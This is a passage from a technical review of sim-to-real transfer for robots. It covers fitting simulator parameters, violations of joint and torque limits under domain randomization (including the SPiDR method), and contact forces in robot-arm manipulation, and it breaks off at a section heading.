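Several of the earlier repairs each depended on one measured number, such as the Minitaur's latency or the static friction in the Saturn Lite's lower leg. Measuring each quantity like this separately is slow, and engineers may have to take the robot apart to do it. With system identification, they instead infer many of these quantities at once from a recording of the robot's motion. In offline system identification, they fit the values before training and then keep them fixed.

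### From a recording to a fitted simulator

The first step is to choose a motion in which every unknown parameter has a visible effect. A common choice is a chirp, a sine wave whose frequency rises steadily, because slow swings reveal friction and fast swings reveal inertia. The robot performs this motion while a computer logs the commands and the joint angles. Engineers then send the same commands to a simulated robot that starts in the same position, and calculate how far the two motions differ. The usual error is the average squared difference in joint angle:

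E(p) = (1/k) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ(p))²

Here θᵢ is the angle measured at sample i, θ̂ᵢ(p) is the angle in a simulator with parameters p, and k is the number of samples.

An algorithm then searches for the parameters that give the smallest error. Many teams use CMA-ES, which draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and scores each one in simulation. It shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the best candidates, then draws again. CMA-ES doesn't need derivatives, so it works even when contact makes the simulated forces change abruptly.

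Finally, engineers validate the fitted simulator by replaying a motion they left out of the search. If the error stays small, they train the policy in that simulator.

### When different parameters fit the same recording

Parameters can be wrong even when the simulation closely matches the recording. Suppose a joint turns steadily at 5 radians per second and loses 2 newton-meters to resistance. A model with 1 newton-meter of constant friction and damping of 0.2 newton-meters per radian per second predicts this loss, but so does a model with damping of 0.4 and no friction. No search can choose between them from this recording alone. At 15 radians per second, however, the first predicts a loss of 4 newton-meters and the second 6. Engineers call parameters identifiable if only one set of values fits the recording.

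Suppose the second model is correct but the search returned the first. The joint's torque limit is 20 newton-meters. When the joint is turning at 15 radians per second, the policy needs 15 newton-meters to accelerate the leg, plus enough to overcome the resistance. The total is 19 newton-meters in simulation but 21 on the robot, which is over the limit. A validation run at 5 radians per second would not have exposed the error. A run at 10 would have, because the models predict losses of 3 and 4 newton-meters at that speed. At 6 radians per second, the predictions differ by only 0.2 newton-meters, which sensor noise could hide.

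Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, analyze a similar trade-off in a simulated mass that a force pushes against damping. If the estimate of damping is off by e₂, the estimate of how strongly the mass responds to force is off, on average, by

e₁ = e₂ · Σuv / Σu²

where u is the force and v the speed at each step. Under a sustained push, force and speed are large together, so much of one error passes into the other. Alternating strong and weak pushes keeps Σuv small. With either kind of push, the fitted simulator reproduced its own recording almost down to the noise. But only the alternating pushes gave accurate parameters and a good prediction of a new motion.

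Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues then had a computer design such motions for a simulated Unitree Go2 with 50 unknown parameters. They trained policies on the fitted values and tested them on a simulated robot with the true ones. A policy trained on the default values had a fall rate of 22%. Fitting the parameters to data from ordinary walking commands reduced this to 2.6%, and fitting them to data from the designed motion reduced it to 0.7%. Two other methods of designing the motion gave such poor estimates that training didn't produce a stable policy. The falls count as violations, but they happened only in simulation. On a real Booster K1 humanoid, the designed motion lowered the prediction error on new motions by 14%, compared with 12% for ordinary commands. They report that the gains in control were limited.

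A better motion helps only within the range that the robot can safely perform. As with the PAMY2 arm, the recording usually stops short of the limits, so the simulator is accurate near the limits only if its equations hold beyond the recorded data. In the example above, recordings at 5 and 10 radians per second would distinguish friction from damping, but they would not show whether the motor runs short of voltage at 14 radians per second.

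### PACE on ANYmal

Bjelonic and colleagues call their identification method PACE, for Precise Adaptation through Continuous Evolution. They tested it mainly on three quadrupeds: ANYmal, a custom robot of about the same weight called Tytan, and the 4-kilogram Minimal. During recording, the robot's body stays fixed in the air and the legs swing freely, because contact would add forces that the robot can't measure. A standing leg also has to move the body, and the body's inertia at the joint is 10 to 100 times that of the leg and motor, so it would hide their effects.

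PACE fits four numbers for each joint:

- the armature, meaning the effective inertia of the motor and gearing
- viscous damping, which grows with speed
- constant friction
- an offset in the measured angle

Each joint has four unknowns and the whole robot shares one delay, so a robot with n joints has 4n + 1 unknowns, or 49 for a quadruped with 12 joints. About 20 seconds of joint-angle readings are enough to estimate them. CMA-ES tests candidate values on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics processor. It estimated a delay of 7.5 milliseconds for both ANYmal and Tytan.

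PACE doesn't fit the PD gains because they can't be identified together with the other parameters. Friction aside, doubling the inertia, the damping and both gains doubles every torque without changing the joint's motion, so joint angles alone can't determine the scale of the torques. PACE treats the gains as known, but it still depends on the motor constant, which relates current to torque. If the assumed constant is 10% off, the fitted inertia and damping compensate for the error and the motion still matches. The simulated torques, and any check of them against a torque limit, would then be off by the same proportion.

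The fit can also absorb errors in parameters it doesn't estimate. On a single Tytan motor carrying known weights, the fitted inertia was within 15% of the calculated value. On the complete robot, the fitted armature of one hip joint was about four times what the motor alone would explain. Part of the excess came from the thigh, whose measured inertia was more than three times the value in the design files. PACE had no parameter for the thigh's inertia, so it fitted a higher armature to compensate.

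The team compared PACE on ANYmal with the current version of the manufacturer's actuator network and with a simulator that had no actuator model. With the legs hanging free, PACE matched the real motion most closely, while the network's errors varied more and included an offset of about 5 degrees. This test probably favored PACE because it used an in-air chirp, the kind of motion PACE is fitted to. On the ground, PACE and the network did about equally well. Policies trained with either model averaged roughly 0.85 meters per second at a command of 1 meter per second. PACE needed no torque sensors and used 20 seconds of data, while the original 2019 network used about four minutes.

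The policy trained without an actuator model could turn on the spot but could not walk forward at 1 meter per second. The robot's motion diverged within about 3 seconds, and a crane caught it. Hwangbo and colleagues had seen a similar result with their ideal actuator model.

PACE's most informative failure was a running policy that reached about 4 meters per second in simulation but peaked near 3 on the real ANYmal, because the battery capped the current at 32 amperes. At 48 volts, that is about 1.5 kilowatts, nearly three times the 556 watts the robot averaged while walking. The fitted simulator did not include the cap. The recordings used to fit it almost certainly came nowhere near 32 amperes, because a hanging leg moves only its own weight. Even if they had, no value of damping or friction could have represented the cap. The battery physically limited the current, so the robot lost speed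 and the battery was never at risk. If the battery had cut the power instead, the same modeling error could have caused a fall.

The recordings also covered a narrow range of frequencies. A policy that runs at 50 Hz can excite motion up to 25 Hz, but ANYmal's suspended frame limited the chirp to 2 Hz. Bjelonic and colleagues advise covering at least twice the highest frequency in the gait, which they put at 1 Hz for walking at 1 meter per second. The 2 Hz chirp just meets that standard for walking, with no margin for running.

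Apart from the fall and the current log, the paper reports tracking, speed and energy, not violations. The team added a safeguard for joint angles that doesn't depend on the fit. When a joint nears an end stop, software shifts the target so that the PD controller's position term is no longer pushing toward the stop when the joint reaches it. The same software runs in simulation. Shifting the target doesn't remove the joint's momentum, so a fast joint could still hit the stop.

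### Does fitting replace randomization?

Bjelonic and colleagues conclude that an accurate fit removes the need to randomize the robot's dynamics. They trained their policies without such randomization. On a running track, ANYmal covered 4.1 kilometers on one battery charge and Tytan covered 6.1. They also credit the precise simulator for ANYmal's straighter-legged gait and a 32% cut in energy per distance, although the 32% figure compares a newer ANYmal with an older one.

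These results show that randomizing the dynamics wasn't necessary for walking on those robots. They don't show whether randomizing them would have prevented violations, because all three ANYmal policies trained without it. Training still varied the ground friction and terrain and included random pushes. A policy trained on one exact set of values doesn't encounter, during training, the shifts that heat and wear cause. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) combines system identification with randomization. It fits the stiffness and damping of each joint in a robot arm and hand by replaying sine waves, then varies those values, along with masses and friction, during training.

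Ground friction is a good candidate for randomization because a recording may contain little information about it. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) tested policies by moving them from one simulator to another with a slippery floor. Identification estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting policy failed. A foot that doesn't slip moves the same way at either value, so a search can find the right one only if the feet slip during the recording.

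### Comparing distributions on Spot

PACE can replay commands in simulation because the robot hangs from a fixed point. A walking robot's motion soon diverges from that of its simulated copy, and restarting the copy from the real state requires quantities that onboard sensors don't measure directly, such as body height. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the overall distribution of joint motion on the robot and in simulation. On Spot, a commercial quadruped made by Boston Dynamics, the team's first policies produced less torque than expected, swung the legs slowly and overshot their joint targets.

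Their main measure was the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that turns one set of values into another. For a single quantity, computing it only requires sorting both sets and averaging the differences between paired values. Suppose a knee's speed in three samples is 2, 4 and 6 radians per second in simulation and 7, 2 and 3 on the robot. The sorted pairs are 2 and 2, 4 and 3, and 6 and 7, so the distance is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67 radians per second. The order in time has no effect, so the two runs don't have to be synchronized. They also used maximum mean discrepancy, which maps the values into a space with more dimensions and compares the two sets' averages there. They applied both measures to joint angles, joint speeds and the policy's commands.

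In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern found the second measure unnecessary. They tested the Wasserstein distance on a simulated Go2 with known friction and armature values. Under the heaviest noise, its estimates were off by 19% on average, compared with 86% for matching the joint readings moment by moment.

Such a measure is poorly suited to checking safety because rare peaks barely affect it. If one simulated sample in 1,000 is 10 radians per second too slow, the distance grows by only 0.01, even if the real robot breaks a speed limit at that sample.

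Miller and colleagues went through the following loop once:

1. They trained a policy with default simulator parameters.
2. They ran it on Spot through four command sequences, five times each. The sequences included fast running, moves in every direction and random changes of command.
3. CMA-ES searched for better parameters over 100 rounds of 10 candidates. For each candidate, the simulator ran the same sequences and calculated the distance to the real data.
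4. They retrained the policy with the best parameters, adjusted some reward weights slightly and ran it on Spot again.

The search covered eight parameters. Two were friction values, one for the hips and one for the knees, and the other six described a torque-speed envelope. The team measured the communication delay separately and set it to 5 milliseconds. Training varied ground friction and body mass but not joint friction or torque limits.

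Spot's top speed under a learned policy was 3.8 meters per second before the fit (3.7 in another passage of the paper) and 5.2 afterward. Gaits with all four feet off the ground, which had failed on the real robot, now worked. In a run at up to 4 meters per second, the new policy's knee commands and torques matched their simulated values more closely than the old policy's did.

The new policy ran about 37% faster than any speed the old one could have recorded, so the fitted equations remained useful well outside the data. This is probably because a few measurements can determine the physical shape of a torque-speed envelope. But at 4 meters per second, both policies had trouble producing enough torque to swing the leg back into position. Miller and colleagues attribute this to power distribution limits in Spot that they had not modeled. As with ANYmal's battery, the search could adjust only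 limits already in the simulator. The fitted envelope may even partly reflect the power limit, in which case it would be wrong whenever the other motors draw less power.

The study reports speed and agreement between simulated and real motion but does not count violations. In one demonstration, Spot slipped on soapy plexiglass, hit the ground with a knee and stayed upright. This is evidence of robustness, as the team says, but many training setups would count the knee contact as a violation.

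Dao and Fern tested more directly what happens when the simulator lacks the right equation. They added a spring to one calf joint of the simulated target robot and tried to reproduce its effect by adjusting friction and armature. The search became unstable, and policies retrained with the resulting values performed far worse than the original policy, whereas a residual model that corrected the joint's torque improved the policy.

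### A linkage missing from the simulator

Legs with linkages have a similar problem. In the quadruped that Hong, Kim and colleagues studied in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms* (2026), linkages let a motor near the hip drive the lower leg. Many simulators replace this mechanism with a simple chain that has one motor at each joint, and convert angles and torques between the two. The conversion gets the geometry right but misplaces some of the inertia. On the real leg, the second motor turns at the sum of the hip and knee speeds, so its kinetic energy is

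½J(ω_hip + ω_knee)²

where J is the motor's inertia as felt through its gears. The simulated chain keeps only ½Jω_knee². It misses the second motor's resistance to hip motion, as well as the coupling through which an accelerating knee loads the hip.

Hong and colleagues added the missing terms, along with the inertia of the linkage. With the knee at 90 degrees, these additions raised the hip's effective inertia by 77% and made the coupling between hip and knee about ten times as large.

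To find the motor's parameters, they drove it with a mixture of frequencies from 0.1 to 100 Hz. Damping mainly affects the response at low frequencies, inertia mainly affects it at high frequencies, and delay makes the motor lag further behind as the frequency rises. Because each parameter affects the response differently, this method avoids the kind of trade-off in the friction example.

The team then had a leg follow a chirp from 0.1 to 25 Hz without touching the ground. Under the simple chain model, the root-mean-square torque error was 3.58 newton-meters at the hip and 4.86 at the knee. With the corrected inertia, the errors fell to 0.90 and 0.61. All versions used the same motor parameters and delay, so the improvement came from the added inertia and damping terms. The team calculated the real torques from motor current, so an error in the motor constant would also affect these figures.

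A second experiment measured force at the ground. The robot stood with one foot on a force plate and pitched its body back and forth five times a second. In every simulator, the pitching speed matched the real robot's to within 5% of its range. But the typical error in foot force was 27.1 newtons with the chain model and about 10 with the corrections. An engineer who checked only the body's motion would have rated the simulators about equally, even though the chain model was much less reliable for checking a limit on contact force.

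Neither experiment set a limit on torque or force, so the study shows better predictions rather than fewer violations.

The team also tested whether wide randomization could make up for the missing terms. They trained a policy on the chain model while varying the inertia of the leg's links by up to 50% and their mass by up to 30%. Over five laps of walking in circles, simulated and real velocity differed by an average of 21.5% of the commanded velocity, compared with 17.3% for the chain model with light randomization and 9.9% for the fully corrected model, each also measured over five laps on the real robot. Varying the links' mass and inertia doesn't reproduce the effect of a motor that resists the motion of two joints at once, so the robot's actual dynamics may have remained outside the training range. Hong and colleagues recommend correcting the known structure first and randomizing only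 the uncertainty that remains.

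## Joint-limit and collision violations under domain randomization

Even a well-fitted simulator leaves some uncertainty about the real robot, and engineers usually account for it with domain randomization. Randomization made results on the Minitaur less variable, but Tan and colleagues judged their policies by reward and falls, which are poor measures of joint-limit violations and collisions. Work by As and colleagues tested for these violations directly. They trained policies across randomized simulators with a cost and a budget, then logged the same cost on two real robots.

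### The same cost in simulation and on hardware

The first robot, a Unitree Go1, followed commands to walk forward, move sideways and turn. Its legs can hit each other before any joint reaches the end of its range, which can cause a fall or serious damage, so the team set a stricter limit. Each step in which any joint is past 75% of its limit counts as 1 toward the budget. For example, a joint that can turn 0.8 radians to either side passes this threshold at 0.6. The team chose joint angles because the robot's sensors measure them accurately without filtering or estimation. Exceeding the budget in this test therefore means that joints spent too many steps near the ends of their ranges, even if none hit a stop.

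The second robot, a remote-controlled race car, had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. Each step within an obstacle's radius added a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed quadrupled the cost. Each step outside the rectangular arena added a cost of 1. A motion-capture system tracked the car's position.

Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a large margin on both robots. On the Go1, this happened with two different learning algorithms. For each method, As and colleagues measured the real costs of five separately trained policies, with several runs of each, so one unlucky training run is unlikely to explain the result.

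An engineer who watched only the Go1's reward would have missed the problem, because the reward fell about as much between simulation and hardware for these policies as for policies from the team's own method, which stayed within the budget.

For the car, the likely physical cause is tire grip. The training simulator used a simplified model with no forces between tires and ground, so the simulated car never skidded. On hardware, the car often overshot its goal, as it would if its tires had less grip than in simulation. The Go1 experiment doesn't show which part of the simulated physics was wrong.

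### Why averaging lets unsafe policies pass

Ordinary domain randomization applies the budget only to the average cost across simulators, so low costs in the easy simulators can offset a violation in the difficult ones. Adding more simulators doesn't solve this. Training favors policies that exploit the averaging whenever breaking the limit earns more reward.

One alternative is to require the policy to meet the budget even in the worst simulator. Robust optimization methods do this by searching for the worst-case dynamics during training. These methods are hard to scale and typically require substantial changes to training software, according to As and colleagues.

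A worst-case rule also fails if every simulator underestimates the cost. In a small example from As and colleagues, a robot chooses once between two actions, either of which can lead to a state that earns reward but incurs cost on every later step. Suppose the first action leads there with a probability of 60% in every simulator and the second with 50%, while on the real robot both probabilities are 10 percentage points higher. If the budget corresponds to a probability of 60%, training picks the first action because it earns more reward and just meets the budget. On the real robot, its probability is 70% and the cost exceeds the budget, whereas the second action would have met it exactly. As and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the error is.

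### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

The team's method is called SPiDR, short for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization. It starts from an upper bound on the real cost:

C(π, real) ≤ E[C(π, sim)] + (γL/(1 − γ)) · E[D]

The first term on the right is the average cost across the randomized simulators, which ordinary domain randomization already controls. D is the Wasserstein distance between a simulator's predicted next state and the real robot's next state. It is averaged over the states and commands that the policy encounters in simulation. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state, and γ is the discount factor.

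With γ at 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small errors at each step add up. Suppose the budget is 25, the average simulated cost is 20 and L is 10. If D averages 0.005, the second term is 4.95 and the real cost is at most 24.95. If D averages 0.01, the bound rises to 29.9 and no longer guarantees that the robot stays within the budget.

To use the bound in training, the team adds a penalty to the cost of every step. In theory, the penalty is γL/(1 − γ) times the largest value of D for any simulator in the randomized range. The largest value is always at least the average, so a policy whose penalized cost meets the budget must also meet it on the real robot. But nobody can calculate D or L without data from that robot. SPiDR therefore substitutes the disagreement between simulators:

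c̃ = c + λv, where v = Σⱼ Var(s₁ⱼ, …, sₙⱼ)

Here n simulators start from the same state and receive the same command, and sᵢⱼ is the jth component of the next state in simulator i. v is the sum of the variances, and λ is a weight the engineer chooses. With λ = 45, a step with v = 0.01 receives an extra penalty of 0.45.

The change to ordinary training is small:

1. The policy runs in many randomized simulators in parallel.
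2. At each step, n additional simulators with other random parameters take the same state and command and predict the next state.
3. The training software computes v from these predictions and adds λv to the cost. The robot's simulated run then continues in its original simulator.
4. A standard constrained learning algorithm trains the policy on the penalized costs.

In tests on three simulated tasks, eight or more additional simulators were enough to stay within the budget, and using up to 32 added little training time.

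Disagreement tends to be high where a small change in physics has a large effect. For a simulated pole on a cart, v peaked when the pole was nearly upright and the motor was pushing. In a quadruped's run, v spiked when the robot stumbled or flipped. A policy trained with the penalty avoids such states or passes through them less often.

On hardware, SPiDR's policies stayed within the budget on both robots, and the Go1 completed every trial without falling. The car drove more slowly and overshot less than with ordinary domain randomization, so it also earned more reward. The Go1 usually fell when it ran policies from RAMU, an existing method. As and colleagues think the main reason is that RAMU trains in a single simulator without randomization. They suggest that combining RAMU with randomization might transfer better, but they didn't test this.

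### Wider ranges and tighter budgets

Randomizing more does not always fix a failure of domain randomization. In simulation, As and colleagues trained policies on the simplified car model and tested them on a more realistic one with tire forces and motor dynamics. The car still exceeded its budget when they widened the range of the throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can drive, from 0.4–0.6 in steps up to 0.1–0.9.

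Two reasons are plausible. Changing the throttle can't reproduce a skid, so the realistic car's behavior may have stayed outside the training range. The wider ranges also added both slow and fast cars, and the slow cars' low costs could offset the fast cars' high costs in the average.

A second response is to train with a smaller budget, so that the policy has room for error on hardware. On the real car, training budgets of 7.5 and 0 both lowered the cost, but neither kept it within the original budget. The zero-budget result is weaker evidence because training failed to find a policy that met that budget even in simulation. Constrained learning algorithms often do poorly with a budget of zero. The result for the budget of 7.5 shows that the margin was too small for this car.

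A smaller budget also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere. If the simulators are accurate on a straight but inaccurate in a fast turn, a uniform margin slows the car on the straight as well as in the turn. SPiDR's penalty mainly affects the turn, provided the simulators disagree there.

The broadest comparison covered six simulated tasks, each with different physics in training and testing. Policies trained in a single simulator or with ordinary domain randomization exceeded the budget on every task, while SPiDR's policies met it on all six. On the car task, SPiDR was the only method to meet the budget.

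### How far the guarantee reaches

As and colleagues describe SPiDR as provably safe, and the proof does hold for the theoretical penalty. But the robots' policies trained with λv. The connection between the two is a second theorem, which states that with high probability

D ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + terms that shrink as n grows

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and ε is an assumed limit on how far the real robot's behavior, and that of each simulator, lies from the randomized simulators' combined behavior. Simulated data alone can't reveal ε. Because the algorithm adds only λv to the cost, λ has to be large enough to cover the ε term too. On their conference poster, As and colleagues call disagreement "a good heuristic", which describes the evidence better than "provable".

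If all the simulators make the same prediction, v is zero and no choice of λ can cover an error they share. The proof assumes that the predicted states always differ by at least some minimum amount, which rules this case out. As and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because many real systems are noisy, but noise in the real robot doesn't make the simulators' predictions differ, so it doesn't keep v above zero.

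The proof also assumes a finite L, so the expected future cost must change gradually with the state. On the Go1, moving a joint slightly past the 75% threshold raises the cost of that step from 0 to 1. Strictly speaking, this jump breaks the assumption. Engineers could replace it with a steep ramp, but L would then be large and the theoretical penalty very conservative.

Shared errors did less harm in the experiments than this analysis might suggest. None of the training simulators for the car included tire forces, so their predictions could not differ about skidding. Their throttle parameters did differ, though, and these plausibly matter most at high speed, where skids also happen. Penalizing differences between the predictions therefore makes the car drive more slowly, which reduces skidding. Several of the other simulated tasks also varied a property in testing that stayed fixed in training,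 such as the length of a pole or of the walker's torso, and SPiDR still met the budget.

SPiDR thus seems to work when an effect missing from the simulators occurs in states where their predictions differ. This is common for fast and unstable motion, but it isn't a general rule. During slow, steady walking, for instance, the randomized simulators' predictions might nearly match at every step while a real motor gradually overheats.

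The team also found that the total penalty was larger than the difference in cost between training and testing in all six simulated tasks, though the margin was close to zero for a walking humanoid.

The choice of λ is the other weak point, because it depends on data from the real robot, even though "zero-shot" normally means that no such data are used. In the procedure that As and colleagues recommend, the engineer first measures the typical size of v in simulation and chooses a range of weights that make λv roughly as large as an ordinary cost of 1. The engineer then runs the policy with the largest weight on the real robot and tries smaller weights until the real cost closely matches the budget. On the car, the team tested weights from 45 to 65, and a weight of 45 met the budget while still producing a policy that reached the goal.

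As and colleagues reply that a sufficiently large initial weight makes the first run safe, and that later runs are only for improving performance. This is reasonable, since the early runs are the most cautious. But simulation alone can't show whether the initial weight is large enough, and they say that choosing it takes prior knowledge, such as how accurate the simulator is. Lowering the weight until the cost matches the budget also removes the safety margin. If a worn gear or a hot motor later raises the cost, the robot will exceed the budget.

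### Perturbing joint torques instead of parameters

If every simulator lacks the same effect, another option is to add disturbances that no parameter of the simulator can produce. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, start from the observation that an error in the physics is equivalent to an extra torque:

M·α + h = τ + δ

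Here M is the simulated inertia and α is the joint acceleration. The term h covers gravity, contact and other forces in the standard simulator, τ is the commanded torque, and δ is the extra torque that would make the simulator move like the real robot.

For example, a leg might have an inertia of 1 kg·m² in the simulator but 1.2 kg·m² in reality. A torque of 6 N·m then accelerates the simulated leg at 6 rad/s² and the real leg at 5 rad/s². Adding a torque of −1 N·m in the simulator makes the simulated leg accelerate like the real one.

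Domain randomization in effect adds extra torques, but only of the kinds that the simulator's equations allow. If no parameter represents a spring in the joint, no random draw will produce a springlike torque. Many simulators also don't let engineers change the softness of contacts during training.

Cha and colleagues instead generate δ with a neural network whose weights they randomize at the start of each episode and never train. The network takes in the robot's motion, commanded torques and foot contact forces, and outputs up to 50 newton-meters of torque per joint and 80 newtons of force on the body. Within an episode, the same inputs always produce the same disturbance, so the policy has to handle a consistent error, much like an error in the simulator's physics, whereas ordinary random noise would mostly average out over a few steps. The network outputs zero when all its inputs are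 zero, because the team assumed that the reality gap is smallest when the robot is still, unpowered and out of contact.

The team applied these disturbances to half of the simulated robots, which it found necessary for learning a proper gait. It also kept random delays of up to 10 milliseconds. A network that responds only to the current state would have trouble reproducing a delay, which depends on earlier commands.

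The test robot was TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 centimeters tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. Its 100:1 gearing makes the real joint torques hard to predict. Cha and colleagues compared their method with domain randomization and with random force injection, which adds random offsets and noise that don't depend on the robot's state. In simulation, they added a spring to each joint or softened the ground, neither of which had occurred in training. Then they ran all the policies on the real robot, on a slightly uneven and slippery laboratory floor:

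| Training method | Joint springs (simulated) | Soft ground (simulated) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | All policies failed | All policies failed | Two of three policies walked |
| Random force injection | All policies walked | All policies failed | No policy walked |
| State-dependent torque perturbation | All policies walked | All policies walked | All policies walked |

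On hardware, the new method produced only one more policy that stayed upright than domain randomization did, which could easily be chance. Its lead over random force injection was larger. Random force injection had beaten domain randomization in simulation but did worse on the robot, so a policy that copes with changes from one simulator to another won't necessarily cope with a real machine. For the same reason, SPiDR's six simulated tasks are limited evidence of how policies will behave on hardware.

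The study measured falls and how well the robot followed its velocity commands, so it doesn't show whether the perturbed policies stayed further from their joint or torque limits. They could use more torque, since they were trained to resist strong disturbances. The method could in principle be combined with SPiDR by giving each of the compared simulators a different random network. The penalty would then include errors that no parameter represents, but neither team tested this.

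### Constrained training on legged hardware

SPiDR's results might suggest that constrained training with ordinary domain randomization generally fails on real robots. An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues points the other way. They trained policies for seven legged robots in simulation, with randomized latency, ground friction, motor friction and controller gains. Then they ran policies on two of the real quadrupeds, Raibo and Mini-cheetah. For Raibo, they recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data on a hiking route and a campus route. (As and colleagues write that this line of work assessed constraints in simulation, which overlooks these measurements.)

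Each cost in the following table is the average share of joints outside their permitted range:

| Limited quantity | Tolerated share | In simulation | On the real Raibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

All three real values are well within the tolerance. The torque cost was about twice as high on the robot as in simulation, but both figures are small enough for rounding to affect that ratio. The simulated terrain also differed from the outdoor routes, so the comparison is only approximate. The tolerance still allows some violations. A torque cost of 0.002 over 25 minutes is equivalent to one joint spending 36 seconds above its torque limit.

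The training method probably helped by leaving a margin. Kim and colleagues maximize

J(π) + Σₖ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π))/t

where dₖ and Cₖ are the budget and cost for limit k, and t is a positive constant. As a cost approaches its budget, the logarithm falls toward minus infinity. Each time the remaining room halves, the pressure to reduce the cost doubles. Training therefore tends to settle some distance inside the budget. An untrained policy starts outside it, where the logarithm is undefined, so the team temporarily raises each budget to just above the current cost.

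In simulation, the constant t controlled the size of the margin. Lowering it from 100 to 10 reduced the joint-angle cost from 0.015 to 0.004, but the robot followed its velocity commands less well. A competing algorithm, P3O, stops pushing costs down once they are within their limits. Its policy finished with a joint-angle cost of 0.025, exactly at the limit, so any increase on hardware would have put it over. Kim and colleagues didn't measure P3O's costs on the real robot.

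On the Go1, As and colleagues used a primal-dual algorithm, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while it is below, so the policy can settle close to the budget. This may partly explain why constraints transferred to Raibo but not to the Go1. However, the robots, simulators and limits also differed, and on the race car, even the deliberate margin left by training with a budget of 7.5 wasn't enough.

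Some limits can only be imposed as constraints during training. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) points out that a simulator can directly enforce a maximum torque or a joint's range, but not a limit on ground reaction forces. Those forces result from the collision itself, so capping them would change the physics of the landing. The paper instead randomly cuts off future rewards when the robot violates a limit, much as Chane-Sane and colleagues did on Solo-12.

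Two-legged robots are a harder test because they fall more easily. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* sets a maximum probability of violating each limit and transfers the trained policy directly from simulation to the real Bolt robot. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) still calls constrained training on humanoid hardware an open challenge. It limits how abruptly a Unitree G1 may move at each step, with separate constraints for the upper and lower body, and reports smooth walking on varied terrain. Smooth motion can help a robot avoid vibrations and torque peaks that break hardware limits, though smoothness isn't itself a hardware limit.

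*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* also enforces limits while the robot operates. An optimizer between the policy and the motors of a six-legged robot follows the policy's commands as closely as the constraints allow. Engineers can add or change constraints without retraining the policy. Tests of the robot included stairs and snow-covered slopes. The optimizer relies on a model of the robot, so errors in that model could still cause violations. Joint-angle limits are easier to enforce than contact-force limits because the robot measures its joint angles directly but has to infer most contact forces from a model.

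## Collisions and contact forces in manipulation

Many robot arms can measure contact force directly, with a sensor at the wrist or torque sensors in the joints. They still exceed force limits, often while completing the task. If an arm forces a peg into a hole and cracks the plastic around it, the run counts as a success under the usual success-rate metric.

### From position error to force

A position controller acts like a spring between the gripper and its target. When an object blocks the gripper, the steady force equals the controller's stiffness times the remaining distance to the target. In a hypothetical example, an arm lowers a part toward a perfectly rigid surface, but a camera error puts the target 2 millimeters below it. A controller with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per meter presses with 40 newtons, while one with a stiffness of 600 newtons per meter presses with 1.2 newtons.

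Real and simulated surfaces also give slightly, so the controller and the surface behave like two springs in a row. Their combined stiffness is

k = k₁k₂/(k₁ + k₂)

where k₁ is the controller's stiffness and k₂ the surface's. For the same 2-millimeter error, the steady forces are:

| Controller stiffness | Soft simulated surface (10,000 N/m) | Hard real surface (1,000,000 N/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 N/m | 13 N | 39 N |
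| 600 N/m | 1.1 N | 1.2 N |

With the stiff controller, a policy could stay well within a 20-newton limit in simulation but press on the real part with almost twice that force. The error in surface stiffness has little effect on contact force when the controller is soft. For assembly, engineers therefore often use impedance control, which lets the arm yield to contact like a soft spring. But a soft controller may push too weakly to overcome friction in the arm's joints.

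### Impact forces

A moving arm also has to stop when it hits something. Suppose it arrives at speed v with an effective mass m, which is how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact. If the surface acts as a spring of stiffness k, the arm stops when the spring has absorbed all its kinetic energy:

½mv² = ½kx²

The compression x is therefore v√(m/k), and the peak force kx is

F = v√(km)

When an arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms makes contact at 0.1 meters per second, the peak contact force is 22 newtons at a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter and 224 newtons at 1,000,000 newtons per meter. The arm would have to approach at 1 centimeter per second to reduce the higher peak to 22 newtons.

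The force peaks after (π/2)√(m/k) seconds, which is 35 milliseconds on the soft surface and 3.5 on the hard one. Making the surface 100 times as stiff raises the peak force tenfold and makes the force build up 100 times as fast. *URF* (2026), which counts tool breakages and safety stops in contact tasks, suggests that this rate matters in itself. Peak force alone did not explain the failures, and rapid build-up after contact played a critical role in tool damage.

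A policy that sends 15 commands per second sends one every 67 milliseconds, so either impact can peak before the next command. Even a low-level controller running at 1,000 Hz updates only three or four times during the hard impact. The policy has to slow the robot before contact, and it won't learn to do so if hard impacts carry only a small penalty in the simulator.

Stiff contact also requires short time steps. If the physics runs at 120 Hz, each step lasts 8.3 milliseconds, more than twice the time the hard impact takes to peak. A simulator that treats the surface as rigid and stops the arm within one step computes an average force of mv/Δt, or 60 newtons. The impact would appear to stay under a 100-newton limit in that simulator, but the real peak would be 224 newtons.

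### The same contact in simulation and on hardware

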